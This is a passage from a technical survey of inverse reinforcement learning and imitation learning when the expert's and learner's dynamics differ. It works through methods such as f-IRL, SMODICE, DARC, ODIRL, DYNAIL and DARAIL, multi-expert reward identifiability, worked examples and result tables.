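$$\frac{\partial\rho_\theta(s)}{\partial r_\theta(s^*)}=\frac{1}{\alpha T}\,\mathrm{cov}_\tau\big(\eta(s),\,\eta(s^*)\big)$$

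If trajectories that pass through $s^*$ also tend to pass through $s$, raising the reward of $s^*$ increases the time spent in $s$. The chain rule then gives the gradient of the whole mismatch:

$$\nabla_\theta D_f(\rho_E\,\|\,\rho_\theta)=\frac{1}{\alpha T}\,\mathrm{cov}_\tau\Big(\sum_t h_f\Big(\frac{\rho_E(s_t)}{\rho_\theta(s_t)}\Big),\ \sum_t\nabla_\theta r_\theta(s_t)\Big)$$

$D_f$ can be any f-divergence, a family of measures of the difference between distributions that includes the Kullback–Leibler and Jensen–Shannon divergences, and the choice determines the function $h_f$. For the forward Kullback–Leibler divergence, $h_f(u)=-u$, so each step raises the reward along trajectories that visit states where the expert spends more time than the learner. The older formula assumes the agent can influence the outcomes of random transitions, so the result is exact only if the dynamics are deterministic.

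The choice of divergence matters more when the dynamics differ. On the line, the forward divergence averages $\log(\rho_E/\rho_\theta)$ over the expert's states and equals $\log(5/3)\approx0.51$. The reverse divergence averages $\log(\rho_\theta/\rho_E)$ over the learner's states and is infinite, because the learner has to pass through cells 1 and 3, where $\rho_E=0$. The forward version therefore suits a learner that must pass through states the expert skipped. Ni and colleagues tested both, but only on learners that could copy the expert exactly.

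In each round, the algorithm trains a policy on the current reward, collects trajectories, estimates the ratio $\rho_E/\rho_\theta$ with a classifier and takes one gradient step on the reward. Unlike AIRL, it doesn't need to estimate a shaping term, because the reward depends only on the state. It can also use a specified distribution over desired states, such as a Gaussian centered on a goal, instead of recordings of the expert.

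For high-dimensional robots, Ni and colleagues compute the covariance over a mixture of the learner's and the expert's trajectories, because the learner's alone give too little guidance early on. They point out that the bias this introduces disappears once the learner's trajectories match the expert's. When the dynamics differ, the trajectories may never match, and the bias would then remain.

With one demonstration and no mismatch in dynamics, the forward version earned 82 percent of the expert's return on Ant, compared with 54 percent for maximum entropy IRL. Ni and colleagues also tested the learned reward by training new policies on it from scratch. These earned 93 percent of the expert's return on Hopper, 88 percent on Walker, 102 percent on Half-Cheetah and 82 percent on Ant. Maximum entropy IRL with a state-only reward did about as well, with 93, 92, 96 and 79 percent on the same four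 tasks.

They also repeated the AIRL paper's test on the ant with two disabled legs. The learned reward produced a policy that scored 141.1, and maximum entropy IRL scored 145.5. Both are slightly above AIRL's published result and less than half of what the true reward gives. Ni and colleagues report a higher score of 232.5 for their best random seed with up to 50 demonstrations, but they give no best-seed result for the other methods. (The paper gives the number of demonstrations in the main test as 16 in one place and 32 in another.)

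This is evidence that a state-only reward can be reused, and that the reward f-IRL learns is about as reusable as the reward from a simpler method. Ni and colleagues learned the reward on the healthy ant and changed the legs afterwards, so this is not a test of learning under mismatched dynamics.

### Matching states from recorded data

A learner that cannot interact with its environment needs recordings from it as well as the expert's demonstrations. *Versatile Offline Imitation from Observations and Examples via Regularized State-Occupancy Matching* (Ma, Shen and colleagues, 2022) presents a method for this case called SMODICE. It takes a few state-only demonstrations and a large set of transitions of mixed quality, recorded under $T^L$. Let $\rho_O$ be the occupancy of these transitions.

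The goal is to minimize $D_{KL}(\rho_\pi(s)\,\|\,\rho_E(s))$, but estimating it would require running the policy. Ma and colleagues minimize an upper bound instead:

$$D_{KL}\big(\rho_\pi(s)\,\|\,\rho_E(s)\big)\ \le\ \mathbb{E}_{s\sim\rho_\pi}\Big[\log\frac{\rho_O(s)}{\rho_E(s)}\Big]+D_{KL}\big(\rho_\pi(s,a)\,\|\,\rho_O(s,a)\big)$$

The first term acts as a reward $R(s)=\log(\rho_E(s)/\rho_O(s))$, estimated by a classifier, which is high in states that the expert visits more often than they appear in the recordings. The second term keeps the policy close to the recorded behaviour. Other f-divergences can replace the second term, and Ma and colleagues often use one that is numerically more stable.

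The best occupancy must obey the conservation law under $T^L$. Attaching a multiplier $V(s)$ to that law in every state turns the problem into a single minimization over $V$, which needs only samples from the recordings. The solution gives each recorded state-action pair a weight that increases with $R(s)+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}[V(s')]-V(s)$. Behavioural cloning of the recorded actions with those weights then produces the learner's policy. The expert influences the result only through $R$, and all information about the effects of actions comes from the learner's own environment.

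In a small version of the diagonal grid example, with recordings of a random walker, SMODICE found a zigzag path along the diagonal, which is the best the learner can do. The divergence it minimizes is technically infinite for every such path, because the learner has to cross cells the expert never entered. A neural classifier avoids this problem in practice because its output is never exactly 0 or 1.

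For the larger tests, Ma and colleagues used one demonstration from an expert with a different body. The table shows how much each method's best score fell compared with its best score when the demonstration came from the learner's own body. ORIL is a version of GAIL for recorded data, and the third method is SAIL combined with an offline reinforcement learning algorithm.

| Learner | Expert | SMODICE | SAIL, offline | ORIL |
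|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half-Cheetah | Torso half as long | 71% | 89% | 92% |
| Ant | Front legs a quarter shorter | 3% | 7% | 42% |
| Ant in a U-shaped maze | Moving point | 30% | 51% | 73% |

SMODICE lost the least performance each time, although it lost most of its performance on Half-Cheetah. For the maze, the classifiers compared only horizontal position, the only part of the state that an ant and a moving point share.

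These tests are easier than they look because the recordings for Half-Cheetah and Ant included nearly 200,000 transitions from an expert with the *learner's* body, along with about a million transitions of random movement. The learner only had to use the demonstration to recognize which recordings show running, rather than discover how to run, and a demonstration from a slightly different body may be good enough for that.

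Ma and colleagues also apply SMODICE to tasks where the user supplies only examples of success, such as states in which a kettle is in the right place. They treat the examples as demonstrations from an expert that teleports to the goal in one step, an extreme case of dynamics mismatch. With 300 example states per task, SMODICE was the only method they tested that learned to open a simulated microwave.

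### A better measure of distance between states

The bound behind SMODICE assumes that the recordings cover every state the expert visits. Yang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Wasserstein Adversarial Imitation Learning*, argue that this assumption often fails when the recordings are poor. They prefer the Wasserstein distance, which requires no overlap between the recorded states and the expert's.

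In the line walk, each transition can be treated as a point with two coordinates, with distance measured as the sum of the absolute coordinate differences. The Wasserstein distance to the expert's transitions is then 1 for the learner and 4 for a learner that stands still in cell 0. Total variation distance is 1 in both cases. A Wasserstein critic can therefore still guide a learner that cannot reproduce any of the expert's steps.

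The distance is only useful if nearby states are similar in a way that matters for the task. Two points on opposite sides of a wall are close in a straight line but far apart for an agent that has to walk around it. The usual way of training a Wasserstein critic relies on straight-line distance. Yang and colleagues keep that method but first map the states into a space where straight-line distance reflects how easily the agent can get between them.

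The map comes from an intention-conditioned value function, which estimates how often an agent will visit a state $s_+$ when it starts in $s$ and heads for a goal $z$. Yang and colleagues write it as a product of three learned parts, $\phi(s)^\top M(z)\,\psi(s_+)$, and keep only $\phi$. They train it on 10,000 state pairs from random movement, about 1 percent of what the learner later collects. The learner then trains in its own environment, with rewards from a critic that takes $(\phi(s),\phi(s'))$ as input.

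With one state-only demonstration and no mismatch, this method, LWAIL, averaged 99 across four robots (Hopper, Half-Cheetah, Walker and Ant), on a scale where an expert scores about 100. On the same robots, it averaged 74 without the learned map, and GAIfO averaged 39. In a maze where the ant has to walk to a goal, SMODICE scored 44 and LWAIL 35, so incomplete coverage does not always hurt SMODICE.

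One experiment bears on changed dynamics. Yang and colleagues added random noise to the learner's actions, which range from −1 to 1, while the demonstration stayed the same. The table shows the effect of noise with different standard deviations:

| Noise | Hopper | Half-Cheetah | Walker | Ant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 111 | 87 | 105 | 81 |
| 0.2 | 108 | 79 | 105 | 77 |
| 0.5 | 108 | 48 | 41 | −13 |

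LWAIL tolerated moderate noise well but failed on Ant under heavy noise. Such noise is a mild form of mismatch, like the random jumps in the grids of Viano and colleagues. The experiment included no other method for comparison, so we cannot tell from it how much the learned map contributed to the robustness.

### Which methods leave a reusable reward

| Method | Expert data | Change in dynamics | Learned reward | New policy trained on it? |
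|---|---|---|---|---|
| I2L | 1 demonstration | Gravity ×0.5, density ×2, joint friction ×3 | On state-action pairs | No |
| SAIL | Number not stated | Density, leg and link lengths | Critic on states | No |
| AILO | 50 transitions (Humanoid 1,000) | Gravity ×0.5, mass ×2, joint friction ×2 | On state-action pairs | No |
| f-IRL | 1 (ant test: 16 or 32) | None while learning; two legs disabled afterwards | On states | Yes |
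| SMODICE | 1 demonstration | Torso ×0.5, front legs ×0.75, point instead of ant | Depends on the recordings | No |
| LWAIL | 1 demonstration | Noisy actions | Critic on pairs of mapped states | No |

SMODICE's reward is the least suitable for reuse because it compares the expert with a particular set of recordings. The same state would get a lower reward if the recordings contained more visits to it.

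A reward on states alone can still go wrong if the learner trains under a mismatch, as the line walk shows. Suppose that the learner can also pause, and that MCE IRL updates the reward of each cell. The learner cannot reach cell 4 without crossing cells 1 and 3, which the expert never visited, so every update lowers their rewards. The final reward penalizes those two cells, although the expert did not dislike them and only stepped over them. A third agent that walks one cell at a time would hurry across cells 1 and 3 and linger in the others. The reward contains no actions, but it still encodes the length of the expert's stride, a property of $T^E$.

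None of these experiments would detect such an error. Ni and colleagues learned their reward in the expert's own environment, where the learner can take the same strides, and the studies that trained under mismatched dynamics evaluated only the policy.

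## Correcting rewards with transition-likelihood ratios

In the line walk, a reward learned under a mismatch ends up encoding the length of the expert's stride. A learner that could measure how the two environments differ could take that difference out of the reward. The tool for doing so comes from ordinary reinforcement learning, where the reward is known and only the dynamics change. Eysenbach, Chaudhari and colleagues (2020), in *Off-Dynamics Reinforcement Learning*, train a policy in one environment, such as a simulator, for use in another where practice is expensive. Their method, DARC (domain adaptation with rewards from classifiers), changes the reward during training to

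$$\tilde r(s,a,s')=r(s,a)+\log T_{deploy}(s'\mid s,a)-\log T_{train}(s'\mid s,a)$$

The two dynamics here belong to the training and deployment environments, because there is no expert. The correction penalizes steps that are common in training but rare in deployment. If the dynamics are the same, the correction is zero.

### Where the correction comes from

Eysenbach and colleagues compare two distributions over whole trajectories. One is the distribution that the agent produces in training, $q(\tau)=p_0(s_0)\prod_t T_{train}(s_{t+1}\mid s_t,a_t)\,\pi(a_t\mid s_t)$. The other is the one they want, in which trajectories follow the deployment dynamics and become exponentially likelier as their reward rises, $p(\tau)\propto p_0(s_0)\prod_t T_{deploy}(s_{t+1}\mid s_t,a_t)\,e^{r(s_t,a_t)}$. Minimizing $D_{KL}(q\,\|\,p)$ cancels the starting distribution and leaves

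$$\max_\pi\ \mathbb{E}_{T_{train},\pi}\Big[\sum_t r(s_t,a_t)+\log T_{deploy}(s_{t+1}\mid s_t,a_t)-\log T_{train}(s_{t+1}\mid s_t,a_t)-\log\pi(a_t\mid s_t)\Big]$$

The last term is the usual entropy bonus, so any maximum entropy reinforcement learning algorithm can solve the problem.

Suppose an action takes the agent through a door with probability 0.8 in training and 0.2 in deployment, and otherwise leaves it where it was. The correction is $\ln(0.2/0.8)=\ln 0.25\approx-1.39$ when the agent gets through and $\ln(0.8/0.2)\approx+1.39$ when it fails, because failure is more likely in deployment than in training. On average, the correction lowers the reward for each attempt in training by $0.8\times1.39-0.2\times1.39\approx0.83$. In general, the average reduction for an action is $D_{KL}(T_{train}\,\|\,T_{deploy})$, which is never negative. The agent may still use the door, but only if the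 reward behind it outweighs this penalty.

### Two classifiers instead of a dynamics model

DARC computes the correction from two classifiers, without estimating the transition probabilities. One predicts from $(s,a,s')$ which environment a step came from, and the other predicts this from $(s,a)$ alone. Each classifier's logit is the logarithm of its predicted odds that the step came from deployment. By Bayes' rule, the correction is the first classifier's logit minus the second's.

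Counting shows why this works. Say the agent tried the door 1,000 times in training and 100 times in deployment:

| Event | Training | Deployment | Logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tried the door | 1,000 | 100 | ln(100/1,000) = −2.30 |
| Got through | 800 | 20 | ln(20/800) = −3.69 |
| Stayed put | 200 | 80 | ln(80/200) = −0.92 |

The difference is $-3.69-(-2.30)=-1.39$ for getting through and $-0.92+2.30\approx1.39$ for staying put. Both match the corrections computed from the probabilities. The first classifier alone would penalize both outcomes merely because the agent tried the door more often in training. DARC did considerably worse when Eysenbach and colleagues ran it without the second classifier.

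In each round, the agent takes one step in the deployment environment for every ten in the training environment (every thirty on one task). Both classifiers train on steps from both environments, and the policy trains on the training-environment steps with corrected rewards. The classifiers see few deployment steps and could memorize them, so DARC adds random noise to their inputs. Eysenbach and colleagues also tried weighting each training step by the probability ratio instead of adding its logarithm to the reward, but that worked less well.

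### What DARC achieves

The researchers tested DARC on four main tasks. In three of them, a simulated robot (a seven-joint arm, Half-Cheetah or Ant) lost the use of one joint in deployment. The researchers disabled the joint whose loss most hurt a policy that ignored the change. In the fourth task, Half-Cheetah earned reward for running in either direction, but in deployment there was a wall behind it. On three of the four tasks, DARC matched or beat a policy trained directly in the deployment environment, with a fifth to a tenth as much experience from that environment. On the arm and the disabled Half-Cheetah, training in the original environment and then fine-tuning in the deployment environment worked as well as DARC.

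An experiment on a small grid shows that the classifiers need the action as an input. In one cell, "up" and "down" had opposite effects in the two environments, but under random exploration, pairs of consecutive states had the same distribution in both. An earlier method called MATL, whose classifier ignores actions, never solved the grid, while DARC solved it in 80 percent of trials.

Eysenbach and colleagues also prove that DARC's return in deployment, including the entropy bonus, is within $4R_{max}\sqrt{\epsilon/2}$ of the best possible, where $R_{max}$ is the largest return of any trajectory and $\epsilon$ is an upper limit on the divergence between the two dynamics, summed along a trajectory. If returns lie between $-R_{max}$ and $R_{max}$, the bound rules nothing out once $\epsilon$ reaches 0.5, and a single attempt at the door already adds 0.83 to the summed divergence.

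The proof also has a gap. The theorem assumes that the best deployment policy earns about the same return in both environments, and the proof wrongly infers that this policy stays within the divergence limit $\epsilon$. If an action leads to a left-hand door in training and a right-hand door in deployment, with the same reward behind each, the returns are equal but the divergence is infinite. The theorem needs the stronger assumption that the best policy mostly takes actions that have similar effects in both environments.

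### Off-dynamics IRL

*Off-Dynamics Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Hetero-Domain* (2021) uses the same ratio when the reward is unknown. The expert demonstrates in the real world, with dynamics $T^E$, and the learner trains in a simulator, with dynamics $T^L$. The method, ODIRL, builds on AIRL, whose discriminator contains a learned reward.

AIRL depends on the shared environment in a way that is easy to miss. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) writes out the log-ratio between the probabilities of a trajectory under the expert and under the learner, and the transition probabilities cancel because both sides have the same ones. Under a mismatch they remain:

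$$\log\frac{p_E(\tau)}{p_\pi(\tau)}=\sum_t\Big[r(s_t,a_t)+\log T^E(s_{t+1}\mid s_t,a_t)-\log T^L(s_{t+1}\mid s_t,a_t)-\log\pi(a_t\mid s_t)\Big]-\log Z$$

where $Z$ is a normalizing constant. An ordinary AIRL discriminator has no place for the leftover terms except the learned reward. ODIRL keeps the form of that discriminator but gives these terms a place of their own inside its learned function $f$:

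$$f(s,a,s')=r(s,a)-\big(\log T^L(s'\mid s,a)-\log T^E(s'\mid s,a)\big)$$

Two classifiers estimate the bracket, as in DARC, so only $r$ remains for the discriminator to learn. Each round goes as follows:

1. The learner acts under $T^L$, and much more rarely under $T^E$. The ratio was 30 or 100 steps to one.
2. The two classifiers train to tell these steps apart.
3. The discriminator trains to tell the demonstrations from the learner's practice, with the classifiers' estimate inside $f$.
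4. The policy takes a step towards higher reward.

Having to take a few steps under $T^E$ is a disadvantage, since most methods for dynamics mismatch need only the recordings. But these steps give the classifiers something the recordings lack, which is examples of what the learner's choices would have led to in the expert's environment.

The experiments covered PointMaze, where a point must get around a wall that is wider in one environment than the other, and Half-Cheetah and Ant with disabled joints. The paper compares ODIRL with AIRL, GAIL, I2L and SAIL, and reports that ODIRL is effective and scales to high-dimensional tasks. With three tasks and three random seeds, the experiments can detect large differences between methods but not moderate ones.

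### Which way the correction points

The formula for $f$ looks backwards at first. If the door works with probability 0.8 under $T^E$ and 0.2 under $T^L$, then $f=r+1.39$ when the expert walks through, so the demonstrated step earns more because it is less likely in the learner's environment. *Off-Dynamics Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024), the journal version, instead describes giving higher rewards to demonstrations that "do not exploit discrepancies" between the environments. But an expert surely exploits a discrepancy when it relies on a door that works four times as often for it as for the learner.

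The algebra is correct, since requiring $T^L e^{f}$ to equal $T^E e^{r}$ at every step gives $f$. Whether the correction rewards or punishes a discrepancy depends on whose attempts are averaged. The average correction in $f$ is $+0.83$ over the expert's attempts at the door and $-0.83$ over the learner's. The journal version's description therefore fits the learner's own trajectories under $f$, but not the demonstrations it mentions. For the demonstrations, it fits $r$ instead, because $r=f+\log T^L-\log T^E$. On the expert's step through the door, $r$ is 1.39 lower than the discriminator's score $f$.

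The rewards $f$ and $r$ serve different purposes. Training on $f$ makes the learner's behaviour under $T^L$ resemble behaviour produced under $T^E$. This is DARC's objective with the expert's environment as the place of deployment, and it would suit a policy that was going to be used there. A learner that stays under $T^L$ has no reason to avoid an action just because it would have turned out differently for the expert. For example, if a bridge has opened since the expert's drive was recorded, crossing it is infinitely bad under $f$, while $r$ attaches no such penalty. This suggests keeping the correction inside the discriminator, where it stops the dynamics from affecting the recovered reward, and training the final policy on $r$ alone. The reward to use in a third environment is also $r$, since $f$ contains both $T^E$ and $T^L$.

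### DYNAIL: the same correction without the expert's environment

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2023) introduce DYNAIL in *Dynamics Adapted Imitation Learning*. The method trains the learner on AIRL's usual reward plus $\eta\,(\log T^E-\log T^L)$, where $\eta$ sets the strength of the correction. This correction is consistent with their main theorem, which bounds how far the learned policy would be from the expert if it ran in the *expert's* environment. They note that the analysis does not extend to the learner's environment unless a reward is available.

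DYNAIL needs no access to the expert's environment, because its classifiers use the demonstrations as their sample of $T^E$. But if the expert never tried the door, the demonstrations contain no data on what the door does in that environment, and the estimated correction there depends on how the networks extrapolate. Errors from this extrapolation should be worst early in training, when the learner does many things that the expert never did.

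In the experiments, DYNAIL had 40 expert trajectories and ran 20 times per setting. The expert was a healthy ant, and the learner was the same ant with no, one or two crippled legs. All methods did well when the learner was healthy, but DYNAIL's lead over the alternatives widened as more legs were crippled. The alternatives included behavioural cloning, GAIfO, and AIRL with and without actions in the reward. DYNAIL also led on Half-Cheetah, an arm and a humanoid, each with one disabled joint. It led again on a four-legged robot on a slippery floor and on Half-Cheetah with a wall behind it. On the wall task it even beat a policy trained on the true reward. That policy had learned to run backwards into the wall, whereas the demonstrations showed running forwards.

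These results are stronger evidence than ODIRL's, but every change reduced what the learner could do. Penalizing the learner for doing what the expert could not do does little harm when the learner has no new abilities. A test that gave the learner a new ability, for example through stronger motors or a new bridge, would show whether the penalty hinders the learner.

DYNAIL's main parameter, $\eta$, can be set without knowing the true reward, which is hard with most methods for dynamics mismatch. The user trains with several values of $\eta$, uses another classifier to estimate how far the learner's transitions are from the expert's, and keeps the value with the smallest divergence. On the ant with one crippled leg, a smaller divergence went with a higher return. This criterion still relies on the assumption that resembling the expert is good, so it could lead the user to choose a learner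 that avoids the new bridge.

### A corrected reward can still fail on deployment

DARC's policy may do badly even when the true reward is known and the correction is in the right direction. DARC makes the agent's trajectories *in training* resemble good trajectories for deployment, but the same policy produces different trajectories once the dynamics change. For example, a robot might train in normal gravity for a world with 1.5 times as much. It can make its training jumps look right for the stronger gravity by pushing off more gently, but that push is too weak in deployment.

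Guo, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Off-Dynamics Reinforcement Learning via Domain Adaptation and Reward Augmented Imitation*, propose DARAIL, which first runs DARC, then uses DARC's training trajectories as demonstrations for a second policy. This policy learns to produce the same sequences of states under the deployment dynamics. It doesn't imitate the actions, because that would only reproduce DARC's policy.

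Practice in deployment is scarce, so the second policy also learns mainly from training steps, with only 1 percent as many from deployment. DARAIL weights each training step by $w=T_{deploy}/T_{train}$, which the two classifiers estimate. Let $D(s,s')$ be the discriminator's probability that a pair of states came from the learner and not from DARC's trajectories. The reward is

$$R=-\log D(s,s')+w\,\big(r+\log D(s,s')\big)$$

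If a step is equally likely in both environments, then $w=1$, the discriminator terms cancel, and the learner gets the true reward. If the step is impossible in deployment, then $w=0$ and only the imitation reward remains. DARAIL is thus largely reinforcement learning on a known reward, with an imitation reward used where the dynamics differ.

Guo and colleagues tested two kinds of change. In one, the training robot had a faulty joint and the deployment robot had no fault, the reverse of DARC's own tests. In the other, gravity in deployment was 1.5 times normal. The table gives returns. Reacher's returns are negative, so values nearer zero are better. "Imitation only" is DARAIL with the known reward removed from the second stage.

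| Robot and change | DARC in training | DARC deployed | Imitation only | DARAIL | Reported optimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half-Cheetah, faulty joint | 6,995 | 4,133 | 6,402 | 7,067 | 8,543 |
| Ant, faulty joint | 5,197 | 4,280 | 3,239 | 5,357 | 6,183 |
| Walker, faulty joint | 3,896 | 2,669 | 2,330 | 4,366 | 3,899 |
| Reacher, faulty joint | −11.2 | −26.3 | −13.9 | −13.7 | −7.2 |
| Half-Cheetah, gravity | 4,897 | 653 | 2,666 | 4,093 | 6,894 |
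| Ant, gravity | 2,170 | 1,587 | 990 | 3,472 | 5,320 |
| Walker, gravity | 4,130 | 257 | 525 | 4,409 | 4,254 |
| Reacher, gravity | −17.2 | −55.3 | −16.5 | −9.5 | −8.3 |

DARC's return fell on deployment in all eight settings, and under changed gravity it lost nearly all of its return on Half-Cheetah and Walker. DARAIL recovered most of the loss. DARC still did worse when given as much deployment data as DARAIL, so the improvement does not come from the extra data. DARAIL exceeded the reported optimum on Walker in both settings, so the reported optimum is a good policy's return rather than the highest possible.

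The "imitation only" column is the most relevant to IRL, where the reward is unknown. Without the reward, the second stage did worse than deploying DARC's policy directly in three of the eight settings. Its returns also varied widely under changed gravity, with a standard deviation of 2,037 around an average of 2,666 on Half-Cheetah. Even this variant had an advantage over IRL, because DARC had used the true reward to produce the demonstrations.

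### When one environment rules a step out

The logarithm of the ratio is finite only if the step has nonzero probability in both environments. DARC assumes that every step possible in deployment is also possible in training, because an agent cannot learn to use a step that never happens in training. A step that is possible in training may still be impossible in deployment. Its correction is then minus infinity, which is sensible because the agent should never rely on it.

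The same infinity is harmful in IRL. In the reversed three-state example, $a_1$ always leads the expert to the good state but leads the learner to the bad state 10 percent of the time. That bad transition is impossible under $T^E$, so $f$ assigns it minus infinity, which makes the average reward of $a_1$ minus infinity. The alternative $a_2$ leads to the bad state in both environments, so its reward gets no correction. A learner trained on $f$ therefore always chooses $a_2$ and earns −9, when $a_1$ would have earned 7.2.

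DYNAIL fixes this case by limiting the correction to between −5 and 5. A slip then lowers the reward by 5 and a success raises it by $\ln(1/0.9)\approx0.11$, so the average reward for $a_1$ falls by only about 0.4 and $a_1$ remains the better choice.

A cap helps less when nearly every step is impossible for the other agent. On the line, the expert moves two cells at a time and the learner one, so every forward step the learner takes gets the same correction of −5, which doesn't distinguish the steps that are closer to the expert's. The same problem arises throughout standard robot simulators because they are deterministic. Liu and colleagues concede in the appendix on DYNAIL that its assumption about possible steps may not hold there.

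The noise that DARC adds to its classifiers' inputs probably explains why the method works in such simulators at all. Its stated purpose is to prevent overfitting, but it also blurs the next states. If two deterministic environments send the agent to points a distance $\Delta$ apart, and both next states carry Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$, the average correction is

$$-\frac{\Delta^2}{2\sigma^2}$$

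Adding noise makes the infinite penalty finite, so that it grows with the size of the difference. With DARC's $\sigma=1$, the penalty is 0.125 for a difference of 0.5 and 4.5 for a difference of 3. In the experiments, both too little and too much noise hurt performance. Eysenbach and colleagues say the method's main limitation is insufficient randomness in the training dynamics, and suggest adding noise to the simulator or using a collection of simulators.

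A later study, *Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, avoids the problem by altering the dynamics so that both environments allow exactly the same steps. This makes its results cleaner but leaves this failure untested.

### Successors since 2024

Most recent work on likelihood ratios keeps DARC's known reward but learns from recorded data. *MOBODY* (2025), which learns a model of the dynamics instead, and *Localized Dynamics-Aware Domain Adaptation for Off-Dynamics Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) both belong to this line of work. *MOBODY* also discusses REAG, a method for policies that take a desired return as input. Correcting each reward does not carry over directly to such policies, so REAG corrects the return.

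The main complaint about methods based on the classifiers is that they still need a large amount of data from the deployment environment. Lyu, Yan and colleagues (2025) make this argument in *Cross-Domain Offline Policy Adaptation with Optimal Transport and Dataset Constraint* and replace the classifiers with optimal transport, the theory behind the Wasserstein distance. Lyu, Xu and colleagues (2024) built *ODRL*, a benchmark for off-dynamics reinforcement learning, and found that no method was best across all kinds of change.

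The two classifiers can also be used as a diagnostic, without correcting rewards. *Completion-Aware Cross-Fidelity Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Line Bus Holding* (2026) uses a simulator and logged data to train a controller that decides how long buses should wait at stops. The classifiers estimate how far the simulator departs from the logs, but in the final training runs the estimate never changed a reward or the weight of a sample. The study notes that the estimate is only as good as the classifiers' ability to generalize to the states in question. Errors of that kind do less harm in a diagnostic than in a reward, because a policy trained on the reward will learn to exploit them.

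## Pooling demonstrations from several environments

If experts demonstrate the same task in two environments, the difference between the environments helps to separate what the experts want from how they get it. The likelihood-ratio methods instead treat this difference as a distortion to remove.

Suppose an expert chooses between two actions, $a$ and $b$, and ends up for good in one of two places, $x$ or $y$. In the *normal* environment, $a$ leads to $x$ and $b$ to $y$. In the *swapped* environment, $a$ leads to $y$ and $b$ to $x$. The expert may care about the destination and also about the action itself, for instance because one action uses more fuel. Let $u$ be the reward of $a$ minus that of $b$, and let $w$ be the discounted value of being in $x$ minus that of being in $y$. A soft-optimal expert chooses actions with probability proportional to $e^{Q}$, so the logarithm of its odds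 of choosing $a$ over $b$ is

$$u+w\ \text{ in the normal environment,}\qquad u-w\ \text{ in the swapped one.}$$

Suppose the expert's recorded log-odds of choosing $a$ are 0.9 in the normal environment, where it chooses $a$ 71 percent of the time, and −0.9 in the swapped one. Adding the two equations gives $u=0$, and subtracting them gives $w=0.9$. So the expert wants to be in $x$ and does not mind which action gets it there.

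Recordings from the normal environment determine only the sum of $u$, the expert's preference for action $a$ itself, and its preference between the destinations. An expert who likes action $a$ by 0.9 and is indifferent between the destinations would produce the same recordings. The two explanations predict different choices in a *merged* environment, where both actions lead to $x$. The log-odds there are just $u$, so the real expert, whose $u$ is 0, chooses $a$ half the time, while a learner that inferred $u=0.9$ predicts 71 percent.

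A state-only reward avoids this mistake by assuming that $u=0$. That is right for this expert but would be wrong for one who was saving fuel. Such an expert would show log-odds of 0.9 in both environments, which no state-only reward can fit because $w$ would have to be both 0.9 and −0.9. With data from two environments, we can therefore determine whether the reward should depend on actions.

### How different the environments must be

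In longer tasks, the value of a destination depends on what the agent can do next, which also changes with the dynamics. Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give the general condition. For a single soft-optimal expert, one can pick any value $V(s)$ for every state and still find exactly one reward that explains the policy:

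$$r(s,a)=\log\pi(a\mid s)+V(s)-\gamma\sum_{s'}T(s'\mid s,a)\,V(s')$$

So one recorded environment leaves one free number per state. With two experts, this formula must give the same reward for both, each with its own policy, dynamics and values $V^1$ and $V^2$. That makes one linear equation per state-action pair, with two unknowns per state. Adding a constant to the reward never changes behaviour, so one degree of freedom always remains. Rolland and colleagues prove that the experts determine the reward up to a constant if and only if

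$$\operatorname{rank}\begin{pmatrix} I-\gamma T^1_{a_1} & I-\gamma T^2_{a_1}\\ \vdots & \vdots\\ I-\gamma T^1_{a_m} & I-\gamma T^2_{a_m}\end{pmatrix}=2|\mathcal S|-1$$

where $T^i_a$ is the matrix of next-state probabilities for action $a$ in environment $i$, $m$ is the number of actions and $|\mathcal S|$ is the number of states.

The swapped-actions example fails this test because its three states require rank 5 and its matrix has rank 4. The recordings don't determine how the reward at the start compares with the rewards in $x$ and $y$, because nobody ever returns to the start. This doesn't matter in the merged environment, where nobody returns either. Rolland and colleagues give a weaker condition for such cases. A reward that fits the recorded experts is good enough for a new environment exactly when recording an expert there would not narrow down the reward any further.

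Sometimes only the weaker condition is attainable. If part of the state changes on its own, as the weather does, no number of experts can reveal whether they like rain, because nothing they do affects it. Rolland and colleagues built a grid where a random wind pushes the agent and the wind direction is part of the state. The reward remained ambiguous no matter how many experts they recorded, but four experts who had experienced different winds were enough to train an optimal policy for winds none of them had faced.

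#### When the recordings are finite

The rank test assumes that the learner knows each expert's action probabilities exactly. Suppose the learner has recordings from a nearly normal environment instead of the swapped one, and that $a$ leads to $x$ 90 percent of the time there and otherwise to $y$. The log-odds in this environment are $u+0.9w$, which is 0.81 for the real expert. The matrix has the same rank as before. But if the estimated log-odds are off by 0.05 in opposite directions, at 0.95 in the normal environment and 0.76 in the nearly normal one, the learner solves for $w=1.9$ and $u=-0.95$ and predicts that the expert will choose $b$ 72 percent of the time in the merged environment. An error of 0.05 is typical after about 1,900 recorded choices. With the swapped environment, errors of that size move $u$ and $w$ by at most 0.05.

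Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2024), in *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give an example where the learner gets the reward exactly backwards. There is a rich state with reward 1 and a poor state with reward 0. In one demonstration environment the actions have no effect. In the other, one action in the poor state slightly raises the chance of staying there. The rank condition holds however slight the effect is, yet the opposite reward makes both experts look almost optimal. In a third environment, the agent can stay in the poor state or move to the rich one for good. A learner trained on the opposite reward loses 4.81 there, when the best possible return, entropy bonus included, is about 16.2. (The paper's formula puts this choice in the rich state, but the figure of 4.81 belongs to the version described here.)

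They replace the rank with an angle. Each environment has a set of reward changes that its expert's behaviour cannot reveal. In the normal environment, these are the changes that raise $u$ and lower $w$ by the same amount. The larger the angle between the hidden sets of two environments, the better the two experts pin down the reward. For the normal and swapped environments it is 90 degrees, and for the normal and nearly normal ones it is 3 degrees. (Constant shifts are hidden everywhere, so the definition skips them and uses the next angle, the *second principal angle*.) If the learned reward makes both experts optimal to within $\hat\varepsilon$, the loss in any new environment is at most

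$$\frac{\hat\varepsilon}{C\,\sin^2(\theta_2/2)}$$

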